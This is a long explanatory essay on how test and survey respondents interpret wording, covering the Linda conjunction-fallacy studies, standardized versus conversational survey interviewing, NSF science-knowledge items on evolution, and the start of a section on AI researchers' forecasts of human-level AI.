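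## What "probable" means in the Linda problem

Even university students tested in their own language can give a common word a meaning the tester did not intend. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether this happens with "probable" in a problem about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Test-takers judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

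Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, put this question to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, and 85% chose the second answer. That answer breaks the conjunction rule, which says that two things cannot be more likely to be true together than either is on its own:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If 100 women fit Linda's description, and 5 of them are bank tellers, 4 of whom are feminists, then a woman picked at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Whatever the numbers, the second chance can't be larger than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

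Tversky and Kahneman named the error the conjunction fallacy. They thought people judged probability by representativeness, meaning how closely Linda resembled their picture of a bank teller or a feminist. When 88 other students ranked statements about Linda by resemblance alone, 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. Rankings by probability were almost identical. When Linda was described only as a "31-year-old woman", nearly everyone followed the conjunction rule.

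### Why describe Linda at all?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that many of these students made no error, because they were not judging mathematical probability. Dictionaries also connect "probable" with what is plausible, credible or likely on present evidence. The German word in Hertwig and Gigerenzer's experiments, *wahrscheinlich*, goes back to a Latin word that combines "true" and "similar".

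One explanation for why students would choose an everyday meaning of "probable" relies on conversational inference, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. Anyone who applies the conjunction rule can answer the question without reading the description of Linda. Students who assume the tester described her for a reason will therefore look for a meaning that makes the description useful, such as "plausible". The feminist bank teller is then a reasonable choice, since nothing in the description suggests work in a bank. This would also explain why people obey the rule when there is no description.

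Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich to find out what they thought "probable" meant. Fifteen of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the problem to an imaginary participant who was not a native speaker and did not know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases of the word were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

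These paraphrases are weaker evidence than they look. The students gave them after answering, so a student who had judged by resemblance without thinking about the word might have described what they had just done. A student who understood "probability" as the tester did might also avoid technical language when talking to a foreigner.

Interpreting "probability" as "possibility", the most common paraphrase, doesn't justify the answer either. If Linda could be a feminist bank teller, she could be a bank teller, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also holds in formal theories of possibility. The answer would be easier to defend if a student meant something looser, such as "easy to imagine", but the paraphrase alone isn't evidence that the student meant this.

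Hertwig and Gigerenzer got better evidence by changing the task. They asked some students in Salzburg how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller, and only then asked about probability. The first question had already given students a use for the description, so they could infer that the second was about something new. Children who are asked the same question twice about two glasses of juice seem to make a similar inference, but it leads them away from the right answer.

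Violations fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, they fell from 82% to 27%, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why this drop was so much larger. The 27% also makes the students' reasoning look slightly better than it was. Of the 16 students in that group who ranked the feminist bank teller last, 5 mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, but 7 thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller. Those 7 obeyed the rule because of a mistaken belief about bank tellers, and might have broken it if the problem had asked about librarians instead.

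In an earlier experiment, Macdonald and Gilhooly (1990) replaced "probable" with "believable". On a scale from 1 (most likely) to 8, the bank teller's average rank moved only from 5.9 to 5.7, and the feminist bank teller's from 4.6 to 4.8. They reported that 89% of people broke the rule with "probable" but gave no such figure for "believable". Hertwig and Gigerenzer predicted similar ranks because they thought students already take "probable" to mean something like "believable". But students who judge everything by resemblance would also give similar ranks, so this result doesn't favour either side.

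### Asking "how many?"

The largest improvement came from asking about numbers of women. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked students to estimate how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students in Munich broke the rule. When these students paraphrased "frequency", 54 of their 55 answers were about numbers.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer concluded that the word "frequency" is hard to misunderstand. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking about frequencies helps, but they explained it differently. They thought a question about a number of people leads test-takers to picture a group, which lets them see that one part of it lies inside another. On this view, which psychologists call the nested-sets account, the original answer is a real error that people avoid when the wording makes the relation between the groups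 visible.

Tversky and Kahneman's evidence came from a problem about a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When they instead described a survey of 100 men and asked how many fitted each description, only 25% did.

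This is a problem for Hertwig and Gigerenzer, because "percentage" is not an everyday word for plausibility, and they counted it as a mathematical paraphrase themselves. Some students may instead have misread the second question as asking what percentage of the men *over 55* had had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman put that question to another group, whose average answer was 59%, compared with 45% among those who had broken the rule. This suggests that not all the students had misread the question this way, though some may have.

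Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried to separate the two accounts with further versions of the Linda problem. The table shows their results from Salzburg.

| What students had to do | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rank the statements by probability | 88% |
| Estimate how many of 200 women fit each statement | 13% |
| Estimate how many women like Linda fit each statement, with no total given | 16% |
| Estimate the probability of each statement for Linda, picked by chance from 200 women | 67% |

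Leaving out the total made almost no difference, and mentioning 200 women while keeping the word "probability" helped only modestly. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed that improvement to the change in answer format, since people break the rule less often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements. They concluded that the word mattered, not the visible group.

But in the third version, students still had to say how many of "these women" were bank tellers, so they had a group to count. In the fourth, they read about a group and then answered a question about one woman, which may have led them to stop thinking about the rest. The nested-sets account can explain both results. The percentages in the health survey distinguish the accounts better. The visible group seems to matter there, although that problem has no description like Linda's to make an everyday meaning attractive.

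### Two opponents and the word "and"

Test-takers can also understand the word "and" differently than the testers meant it. A host who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who is either. Suppose that 60 of the 100 imaginary women are feminists who do not work in a bank. If "bank tellers and active feminists" means women who are both, there are 4, but if it means everyone in either group, there are 65.

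Hertwig thought this ambiguity explained a result Kahneman and Tversky published in 1996. One group had estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and another how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave higher numbers, although the question was about frequency. When Hertwig repeated the experiment in Munich, the average estimates were 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". A third group, asked about "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", gave an average of 125.

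Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the three experiments they designed. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as meaning people who belong to either group. He predicted that people would no longer give higher estimates for it than for bank tellers alone, and Kahneman predicted that they still would.

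Each person saw only one of the descriptions in the table below. The experiments differed in how many other groups, such as high school teachers, each person had to estimate. The figures are average estimates out of 100 women.

| Description | One other group | No other group | Five other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers *and* feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
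| Bank tellers *and are* feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction was right in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Neither had expected this pattern. The meaning of "and are" does not depend on whether the list also mentions teachers, so ambiguity cannot explain why the higher estimates appeared in some experiments but not in others.

Kahneman suggested that comparing several groups encourages people to judge quickly by resemblance, whereas people who see a single description read it more carefully. Hertwig replied that the choice of other groups can itself create the effect. Adding five groups lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the estimate for the "and are" wording. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that they had found conditions in which people do not rely on resemblance.

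Kahneman also suggested having people shade a diagram of two overlapping circles to show what they took "and" to mean. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss did this in Berlin for *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (2008). Of 59 people who estimated the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 shaded both circles completely. Those 14 gave an average estimate of 59 out of 100, compared with 10 among those who shaded the overlap. A separate group's estimate for bank tellers was 7, not significantly different from the 10 given by those who shaded the overlap.

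The shading also came after the estimate, but it is better evidence than the Munich paraphrases. No participant had estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, so none had inconsistent answers to justify. Also, 27 of the 59 had asked the experimenter during the task what "and" meant.

Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used the same procedure in two new experiments and report results that contradict these findings. The disagreement matters less for the original problem, which Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge does not have this ambiguity, since "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" clearly gives her both attributes. Misreading "and" may have raised some estimates in later experiments, but it does not explain the original 85%.

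### Bets and extra answer choices

Students may also have misread the shorter statement. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", the words "bank teller" can seem to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, much as children take "flowers" to mean the other flowers. Only 1 of the 100 imaginary women fits that reading, while 4 are feminist bank tellers, so the usual answer would be correct. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, between 20% and 50% of people read it this way in most studies.

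Tversky and Kahneman tried to block this reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement. With a rating scale, violations fell from 82% to 57%. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes a further argument from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Tversky and Kahneman had also given the two statements to different people, so nobody could contrast them. The feminist bank teller still got the better average rank, 3.3 against 4.4, so the "not a feminist" reading cannot be the only cause. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that "probable" is just as ambiguous for people who see only one statement.

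Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. In another problem, students bet on a sequence of colours from a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, but 65% of those playing for real money chose it. Students may have misunderstood even this bet. If they thought it was on the number of reds and greens in any order, the longer sequence was the better choice.

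In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson worded their bets more carefully. People divided money among three statements, such as "A", "A and B" and "A and not B", and a note explained that a bet on two events paid only if both happened. This guarded against misreading "and" or "A". According to Hertwig and colleagues, people put significantly more money on "A and B" than on "A" in two of the five tasks. By a stricter standard, which counts any money placed on two events as a mistake, the average violation rate was 76%. The stricter standard makes sense because money placed on "A" would win whenever a bet on two events did, and sometimes when it did not. But people who like to spread their bets can violate it without believing that two events are more likely than one.

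Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, also used three answer choices. In one problem, which Hertwig and colleagues describe, people imagined 100 Scandinavians picked at random and judged which group was largest: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair and without blue eyes. Because the third choice already covers blond people without blue eyes, it would be odd to read the first as excluding blue eyes. The question also does not mention probability. Still, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes.

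This result is awkward for both accounts of frequency wording, because the question asked about numbers of people and listed the groups one after another. Hertwig and colleagues argue that ranking groups introduces an ambiguity that estimating their sizes avoids. They may be right, but it is hard to think of an everyday meaning of "most numerous" that would make the answer correct.

### How many of the answers were misunderstandings?

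Adding "whether or not" removed about 30% of the violations in the Linda problem. The bet removed about 34%, and the earlier question about typicality removed 33% when people did not think aloud. It is reasonable to guess, then, that misunderstanding accounts for around a third of the original violations. Asking "how many" cut violations from 88% to 13%, so if that whole benefit also came from a clearer meaning, the share would be about 85%. On the nested-sets account, though, much of that benefit came from helping people avoid a real error.

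The guess of a third could be too high or too low. Most of these changes clarified only one part of the question, so some students may still have misread another part. But the changes may also have made students think harder. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that betting draws attention to cases where one bet pays and the other does not.

Paying for the right answer has the same two effects. Students have a reason to concentrate, and they also learn that the question is not a matter of opinion. One of Tversky and Kahneman's students said afterwards, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the Linda problem to students in California, and 58% of those working alone broke the conjunction rule. Among other students, who were told that there was a correct answer and that it was worth $4, 33% did.

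Discussion helped even more. Among students who could talk in groups of three before giving their own answers, 26% broke the rule without the reward and 10% with it. Leaving "single" out of Linda's description lowered the rate among unpaid students working alone from 58% to 36%. These differences show that the original 85% is not a fixed measure of how badly people reason.

The effect of statistical training is just as hard to interpret. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% broke the rule on the rating scale, compared with 82% of undergraduates. The courses taught them both the rule and what a tester is likely to mean by "probability", and either could explain the difference.

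*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of this research, concludes that the original error rates were somewhat inflated, but that people can still get more than half of judgments wrong on carefully worded problems. Researchers choose such problems because they tend to mislead people, so this doesn't mean that people get half of all such judgments wrong in daily life.

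The review also describes an experiment in which participants learned that someone had a degree in violin performance, then chose the most probable of three statements: that this person was an expert mountaineer, a mountaineer who gave music lessons, or a mountaineer who owned an umbrella. Participants thought a mountaineer with this degree was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. Yet 83% of those who broke the rule chose the music lessons. They seem to have been judging how well the degree supported each statement.

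They may have thought that this was what "probable" meant, or meant to judge probability and answered an easier question without noticing. Smedslund's circle makes it hard to tell which, because both would produce the same answers. People's reactions to an explanation help somewhat. Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors a similar problem about a patient's symptoms, and on average 91% of answers broke the rule. Of 62 doctors asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had not assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only one. When Tversky and Kahneman explained the error to another group of 24 doctors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers, though people who had only used "probable" in a different sense could easily have done so.

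## Factual survey questions: what counts as furniture

People can also misunderstand questions about plain facts. United States government surveys ask whether people did any work for pay last week, how many people live in their home and whether they have bought household furniture. The government uses the answers to help calculate figures such as the unemployment rate and the Consumer Price Index, which tracks inflation.

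Psychologists still argue about how to read "probable" in the Linda problem, but the agencies behind these surveys have written official definitions of their main terms. Household furniture, for example, includes tables, sofas and mattresses, but not lamps, garden chairs or furniture for babies. Researchers can therefore check whether an answer fits the intended reading. Respondents, the test-takers in a survey, usually don't hear the definitions.

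### The same words for everyone

Most survey organizations strongly prefer standardized interviewing, according to *Quantitative conversations*, an article on rapport between interviewers and respondents. In this method, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer can repeat the question or say "Whatever it means to you", but is not allowed to explain the word.

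The WAIS-III, a 1997 edition of the Wechsler intelligence test for adults, had a similar rule. Its manual instructed examiners not to reword any general-knowledge question, but to repeat it if someone seemed to have misunderstood. Judge Grady expected a competent examiner to notice a child's misunderstanding and ask again, but under this rule the child would hear the same words again.

The rule is mainly meant to keep interviewers from influencing answers. If one interviewer says that lamps count as furniture and another says they don't, the first will record more furniture buyers even if both speak to similar households. Standardized interviews are also shorter, and interviewers need less training.

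Interviewers can have a large influence on survey answers. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* reports on a study in three Zambian border towns, where 16 interviewers each questioned at least 60 women. Despite careful training, differences between interviewers accounted for about a sixth of the variance in answers on average, and almost a third for questions about violence and psychological ill-health.

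A standard formula shows how much information this can cost. Let *n* be the number of interviews, *m* the number each interviewer conducts, and *ρ* the share of variance that lies between interviewers. The survey is then about as precise as one with this many independent answers:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 960 interviews, 60 per interviewer and *ρ* = 1/6, the effective sample size is about 89. Questions about furniture are less sensitive than questions about violence, so their *ρ* is probably much smaller, but survey organizations still have good reason to worry about it.

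The alternative is conversational interviewing. The interviewer still reads the question as written, but can then use any words that help the respondent understand it as the survey's designers intended.

### The floor lamp and the babysitter

*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) compared these methods. In the study, 55 professional interviewers from the Census Bureau telephoned 109 people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from government surveys. The respondents answered for fictional people, using floor plans, job descriptions and shop receipts, so the researchers knew the right answer to every question. The interviewers could not see these documents.

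Each respondent had six clear cases and six unclear ones. One question was "Has Kelly purchased or had expenses for household furniture?" The receipt was for an end table in the clear case and a floor lamp in the unclear one. The right answer for the lamp was no, although the shop's name on the receipt was "Katz's Furniture Mart".

Another question asked whether Pat had more than one job last week. Pat babysat for one family all week in the clear case, and for different families on different days in the unclear case. Officially, the unclear case is still one job, because babysitters commonly do the same type of work for several employers.

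Respondents nearly always got the clear cases right, whatever the interviewer was allowed to do, but the interviewing method made a large difference for the unclear cases. The table combines figures from Schober and colleagues with some from a later review, Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (2005).

| What the interviewer could do | Right answers in unclear cases | Median length of interview |
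|---|---|---|
| Give no explanation | 27% | 3.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition if asked | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| Explain in their own words if asked | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition whenever it seemed necessary | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| Explain in their own words whenever it seemed necessary | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

The researchers collected the data for the first and last rows in 1996 and the rest in 1998, so small differences between the other rows may not mean much. But the gap between 27% and 87% comes from interviews in the same year.

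The clear cases show that respondents could read a receipt and answer a question about it, so *a* in the model from the first section was close to 1. The researchers designed the unclear cases so that a different reading would usually lead to a wrong answer, so *g* was near 0. Because *a* and *g* are roughly known, the score is a fair estimate of *u*, the chance that a respondent takes the intended reading.

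The researchers deliberately chose exceptions from the official definitions, so the 27% does not mean that people misunderstand three-quarters of such questions in real surveys. Nor does it mean that the respondents used English badly, since calling a floor lamp furniture is an ordinary use of the word, even though it doesn't match the survey's definition.

Interviews took more than three times as long when interviewers could explain terms freely as when they gave no explanations. Much of the extra time was wasted, because interviewers and respondents also used more than four times as many words on the clear cases, where nobody needed help.

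In a second study, Schober and colleagues asked 11 other interviewers from the same centre to work as they normally did. Their 21 respondents were right in 98% of clear cases and 36% of unclear ones. The interviewers kept to the strict rule about four-fifths of the time. In the unclear cases where they broke it, 79% of answers were right. For example, one respondent, asked how many bedrooms a house had, said, "Originally two, but they're using three." The interviewer then asked whether two of the rooms had been designed as bedrooms, which is what the official definition counts. The 79% may slightly overstate how well this approach works, because the interviewers chose when to step in.

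### Why respondents rarely ask

Even when interviewers were free to explain, respondents asked for help in only 47% of the unclear cases. When interviewers could not explain, respondents asked for help on 1.6% of all questions.

A respondent with a receipt for a lamp knows the word "furniture" and may not suspect that the survey uses it differently. Conrad and Schober add that people expect survey designers to choose words respondents will understand, and that a wrong answer has no consequences for the respondent.

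People might also avoid asking because it is embarrassing or takes effort. To reduce both problems, the researchers gave the same questions on a computer, where respondents could click for a definition. Respondents who were told to use the definitions to make sure they understood did so in 83% of unclear cases on average, compared with 23% for those told only that definitions were available. Most people evidently need a reason to think that a familiar word might have an unfamiliar meaning.

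People also check definitions more often when they have a use for the answer. In another experiment that Conrad and Schober describe, some people answered a survey question about the number of bedrooms in a house, while others needed that number to look up the rent. The floor plan showed two bedrooms and a den that someone slept in. In unclear cases like this one, people doing the rent task checked definitions 48% of the time, compared with 23% for those answering the survey.

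Survey designers can make respondents doubt their understanding of a term by putting part of its definition in the question. When the added detail did not apply to the respondent's case, such as a note about live-in servants, requests for the full definition rose from 25% to 43%. When the detail did apply, requests stayed about the same (21%), presumably because it had already answered the respondent's question.

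### Answers about real homes

Half the cases in the laboratory were unclear by design. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) tested whether unclear cases are common enough to matter in real life. Interviewers called 227 people across the United States and asked them ten questions about their homes and purchases. About a week later, a different interviewer called and asked the same questions. The first interview was always standardized. The second was standardized for 118 people and conversational for the other 109.

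People changed 11% of their answers when the second interview was standardized and 22% when it was conversational. The 11% rate is normal for repeated surveys and probably reflects memory lapses and other ordinary errors. The additional changes in the conversational interviews suggest that misunderstanding affected at least one answer in ten.

One respondent had a sister at college. In the first interview, the respondent said that five people lived in the household, then mentioned the sister. The interviewer asked how many the respondent would say lived there, and recorded five. The second interviewer explained that people away at school don't count, and the respondent changed the answer to four.

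People who reported a purchase also listed what they had bought. In standardized interviews, only 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% in conversational ones. Many people had counted beer and wine as "whiskey or other liquors", or the cost of driving to a new home as a moving expense.

These errors did not cancel out. On the purchase questions, people in conversational interviews changed 59 answers to no and only 31 to yes. With 109 people answering five such questions, this lowered the share of yes answers by about 5 percentage points. A larger standardized survey would have made the original figure more precise without removing that error.

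The conversational interviewers warned people at the start that official definitions might differ from their own, so the benefit may come partly from the warning. People who have just heard a definition tend to list purchases that fit it, and Conrad and Schober had no receipts or records to check the lists against.

Despite the warning, respondents in the transcribed conversational interviews asked for an explanation on only 4% of questions. Interviewers gave nearly all their explanations without being asked, often right after reading the question.

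### Interviewer influence and cost

Interviewers who explain questions in their own words may explain them wrongly. In the household survey's transcripts, they gave correct definitions on 116 of the 121 questions where they gave any. But the survey had only five conversational interviewers, who each had to master ten questions, and a full government survey can contain many more definitions.

An experiment in Germany provides better evidence on whether interviewers influence answers more when they can explain the questions. Brady West and colleagues describe its design in *Nonresponse and measurement error variance among interviewers in standardized and conversational interviewing* (2018). They drew a national sample of employed people from official records and randomly assigned interviewers to use either standardized or conversational interviewing. The interviewers asked difficult questions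 face to face, and the researchers could compare the answers with the records.

In a companion article, *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (2018), West and colleagues report that conversational interviewing improved the answers. It did not often or substantially make answers given to the same interviewer more similar. Where it made them slightly more similar, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of precision.

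An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that 20% of households have bought furniture. A standardized survey gives 25% on average, with a standard error (the typical chance error) of 1 percentage point. A conversational survey gives 21% on average, but differences between interviewers raise its standard error to 2 points. The typical total error combines the two parts:

standardized: √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1 points

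conversational: √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 points

The conversational survey is less consistent but usually more accurate. If people already understood the question well, the standardized survey would be better.

The household interviews took a median of nine minutes when conversational and five when standardized. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) reports a smaller increase from conversational interviewing in a working national survey about the economy. After the normal interview, interviewers asked 490 people ten of the questions again, which took 3.4 minutes with explanations and 2.4 without. The benefit may have been smaller too. On the five factual questions, people changed 9.0% of their answers with explanations and 6.8% without. The other five asked for opinions or expectations, for which a correct answer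 is harder to define.

Interviewers could save time by explaining terms only when a respondent needs it, but they find this hard to judge. Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018) report in *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing* that interviewers often explained terms when respondents had shown no sign of confusion. Hubbard and colleagues found that interviewers who were better at reading a speaker's tone of voice finished the repeated questions about half a minute sooner, with about as many changed answers.

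Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, studied 131 interviews about tobacco. When people answered the questions again afterwards with standard definitions, 12% changed their answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their lives. Some explanations given during the interviews had failed, and some seemed to make understanding worse. Some misunderstandings made no difference to the answer. For example, someone who wrongly thinks van hire counts as a moving expense will still answer correctly if they have not moved.

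### Asking people what a question means

Survey designers can also look for misunderstandings before the survey begins. In cognitive interviewing, a few people answer draft questions while thinking aloud, or say afterwards what they took a question to mean. The designers then reword the questions that people misunderstood. Martiniello used a similar method when she asked Spanish-speaking children to explain mathematics problems.

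This works best when many people make the same few mistakes. In the household survey, 130 of the 139 misunderstandings about moving expenses came from counting either the family's own travel or a move without professional movers. Conrad and Schober suggest asking about "professional moving" and excluding the respondent's own transport costs, which would probably have prevented most of them. The furniture question would be harder to fix, because people had trouble with 23 of the 26 parts of its definition, and a question that covered them all would be very long.

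Web surveys can show a definition beside each question without an interviewer. In an experiment with 1,014 people, Spiegelman and Conrad found that answers fitted the definitions best when people could both read and hear them, with the wording adapted for the written and spoken versions (*Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, 2025). The definitions still help only if people pay attention to them.

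A small round of cognitive interviews can miss a rare problem. If 5% of households have a child away at college, there is about a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) that 15 randomly chosen people include none from such a household. Designers might then never learn that "live in your home" is unclear. The agencies had already tested all the questions in the laboratory and household studies, and people still misunderstood them.

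Cognitive interviews can also suggest problems that do not exist. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, analysed 67 interviews about a draft health questionnaire. One question asked how important it is to judge people by their own actions and not by those of their relatives. The interviewers asked 41 people whether they had thought of an unlikely reading, that strangers were doing the judging, and asked the other 26 an open question about whom they had pictured.

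On average, people agreed with 45% of the unlikely readings when the interviewer suggested them. With open questions, they mentioned the same readings only 23% of the time, usually along with another reading. People without a bachelor's degree agreed with 53% of the suggestions, compared with 31% for those with one, but education made little difference when the questions were open.

Conrad and colleagues conclude that many people were simply agreeing with the interviewer. Some may instead have recognized a thought they would not have mentioned unprompted, though Conrad and colleagues doubt they could have forgotten it so quickly. People may also have misunderstood the follow-up questions. Many asked whether the respondent had thought *only* of one situation, and a person who missed the word "only" could truthfully say yes after thinking of several. Conrad and colleagues advise interviewers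 to start with open questions and to suggest a reading only after a respondent has said something that points to it.

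## Survey questions about evolution and about the arrival of human-level AI

An interviewer can explain what counts as furniture because the survey has an official definition. For questions about what people know about evolution or expect from AI, the right reading is harder to determine, and a small change in wording can greatly change the answers.

Such a change in answers has three possible explanations. Respondents may have misread a term in one version. The two versions may ask different questions, so people can answer them differently without contradicting themselves. Or respondents may have no settled view and form one on the spot based on the wording.

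### "According to the theory of evolution"

The US National Science Foundation has long used short quizzes to track what Americans know about science. One true-or-false statement is that present-day humans developed from earlier animal species. Another is that the universe began with a big explosion. The right answer to both is "true".

Americans do badly on these two items. According to the National Science Board's *Science and Technology* (2018), 52% answered the first correctly in 2016 and 39% answered the second correctly, while 81% knew that the continents move. In Japan, 78% answered the evolution item correctly in 2011, but only 28% knew that electrons are smaller than atoms, compared with 48% of Americans. General ignorance of science therefore seems a poor explanation for the American result on evolution.

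In 2012 the survey randomly gave half of its respondents the original statements. The other half saw the same statements with a preface, either "according to the theory of evolution" or "according to astronomers". A second experiment in 2016 used other wordings. The table shows how many people answered correctly.

| Statement | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans developed from earlier species | 48% | 52% |
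| The same, "according to the theory of evolution" | 72% | – |
| Elephants descended from earlier species | – | 74% |
| The universe began with a big explosion | 39% | 39% |
| The same, "according to astronomers" | 60% | 69% |
| The universe has been expanding ever since it began | – | 64% |

The 2012 survey had 2,256 respondents, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020). Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points between halves of about 1,100 people each. The preface added 24 points on evolution and 21 on the big bang.

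Respondents can take the original statement as a question about what science has found or what they believe. The preface rules out the second reading. If 72% of people can say what the theory of evolution holds and only 48% call it true, about a third of those who know the theory reject its account of humans.

That estimate may be too high, because the preface also gives a hint. Someone who has never heard of the big bang might guess that a statement attributed to astronomers is true. Testers could measure this guessing with a false statement, such as "according to astronomers, the Sun goes around the Earth". A similar check showed that some children in the teddy experiments were just repeating "the same".

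The elephant statement doesn't mention experts, however, and 74% of people got it right. Most respondents evidently understand what it means for an animal to descend from earlier species, so misreading that phrase can't explain much of the low score on the statement about humans. Many people seem to accept evolution in other animals but not in humans.

Religion probably explains much of this. The Pew Research Center (2019) replaced its older format, which asked about evolution first and God's role afterwards, with a single question so that people would not have to choose between science and religion. One of the three answer choices let them say both that humans had evolved and that God had played a part. Scientific American's *How Many Creationists Are There in America?* reports that the format made almost no difference to people with no religious affiliation. In one format, 87% of them said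 that humans had evolved, and in the other, 88% did. Among white evangelical Protestants, nearly everyone who accepted evolution in either format also said that God had a role in it, so a question about evolution alone leaves out an important part of their answer.

### Knowledge or belief?

The National Science Board, which oversees the foundation, left both items out of its 2010 report on science and technology. Physics Today's *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey* (2010) quotes the board's explanation that the items were "flawed indicators of scientific knowledge". Jon Miller, who had devised the evolution item, was among the critics of this decision. According to NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*, a summary by an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, the board eventually admitted that the omission was a mistake. The board's reports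 have discussed the items again since 2012 but no longer count them towards the knowledge score.

A good argument for the original wording is that knowing a scientific fact includes accepting it, so a person who can recite the theory of evolution but rejects it lacks something the test should measure. The other items in the quiz have no preface either. A respondent who says that the Sun goes around the Earth, and adds that astronomers disagree, still gets the item wrong, and few people would call this unfair. The board itself raised a similar possibility, that people who reject human evolution for personal reasons may also understand less of science in general.

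The board could use the nine items that still count towards the score to check whether rejecting evolution reflects a wider lack of understanding. If it does, the original item should separate people who know a lot of science from people who know little at least as well as the prefaced one, but it separates them less well. People who got the original evolution item right scored 1.1 points higher on the nine items than people who got it wrong, and with the preface the difference was 1.7 points. For the big bang, the differences were 1.3 and 1.7. The elephant version of the evolution item did no better than the original, at 1 point, so a wording that produces more right answers isn't necessarily a better measure of knowledge.

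*Do people who deny evolution know less about it than others?* (2014), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes a result from Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, who compared religious and less religious people with the same score on a broader test of science comprehension. At an average level of comprehension, a relatively religious person had about a 30% chance of getting the evolution item right, 50 percentage points below a less religious person. This is differential item functioning, and in school testing even a 10-point gap is unusual. Among religious people, those who understood more science did no better on the item, and if anything slightly worse.

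Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project concludes that the evolution item measures religious and cultural identity, not science comprehension. This seems right for religious respondents, but it goes a little too far as a general claim, because the original item weakly tracks knowledge in the population as a whole.

The evidence on evolution therefore favours the explanation that the two wordings are different questions. People who know what biologists think and disagree with them can answer both truthfully. Their refusal to call the statement true helps show how many Americans accept evolution, but it is misleading to report it as a lack of knowledge. The evidence on the big bang is less clear, because fewer people may have a firm opinion about how the universe began, and some of those who said "true" after the preface may only have been deferring to astronomers.

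### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers several times when machines will outperform people at everything. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) took part.

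The survey randomly gave respondents one of two questions. One group, with 1,714 usable answers, estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group, with 774 respondents, estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions excluded jobs or tasks that inherently require a human, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

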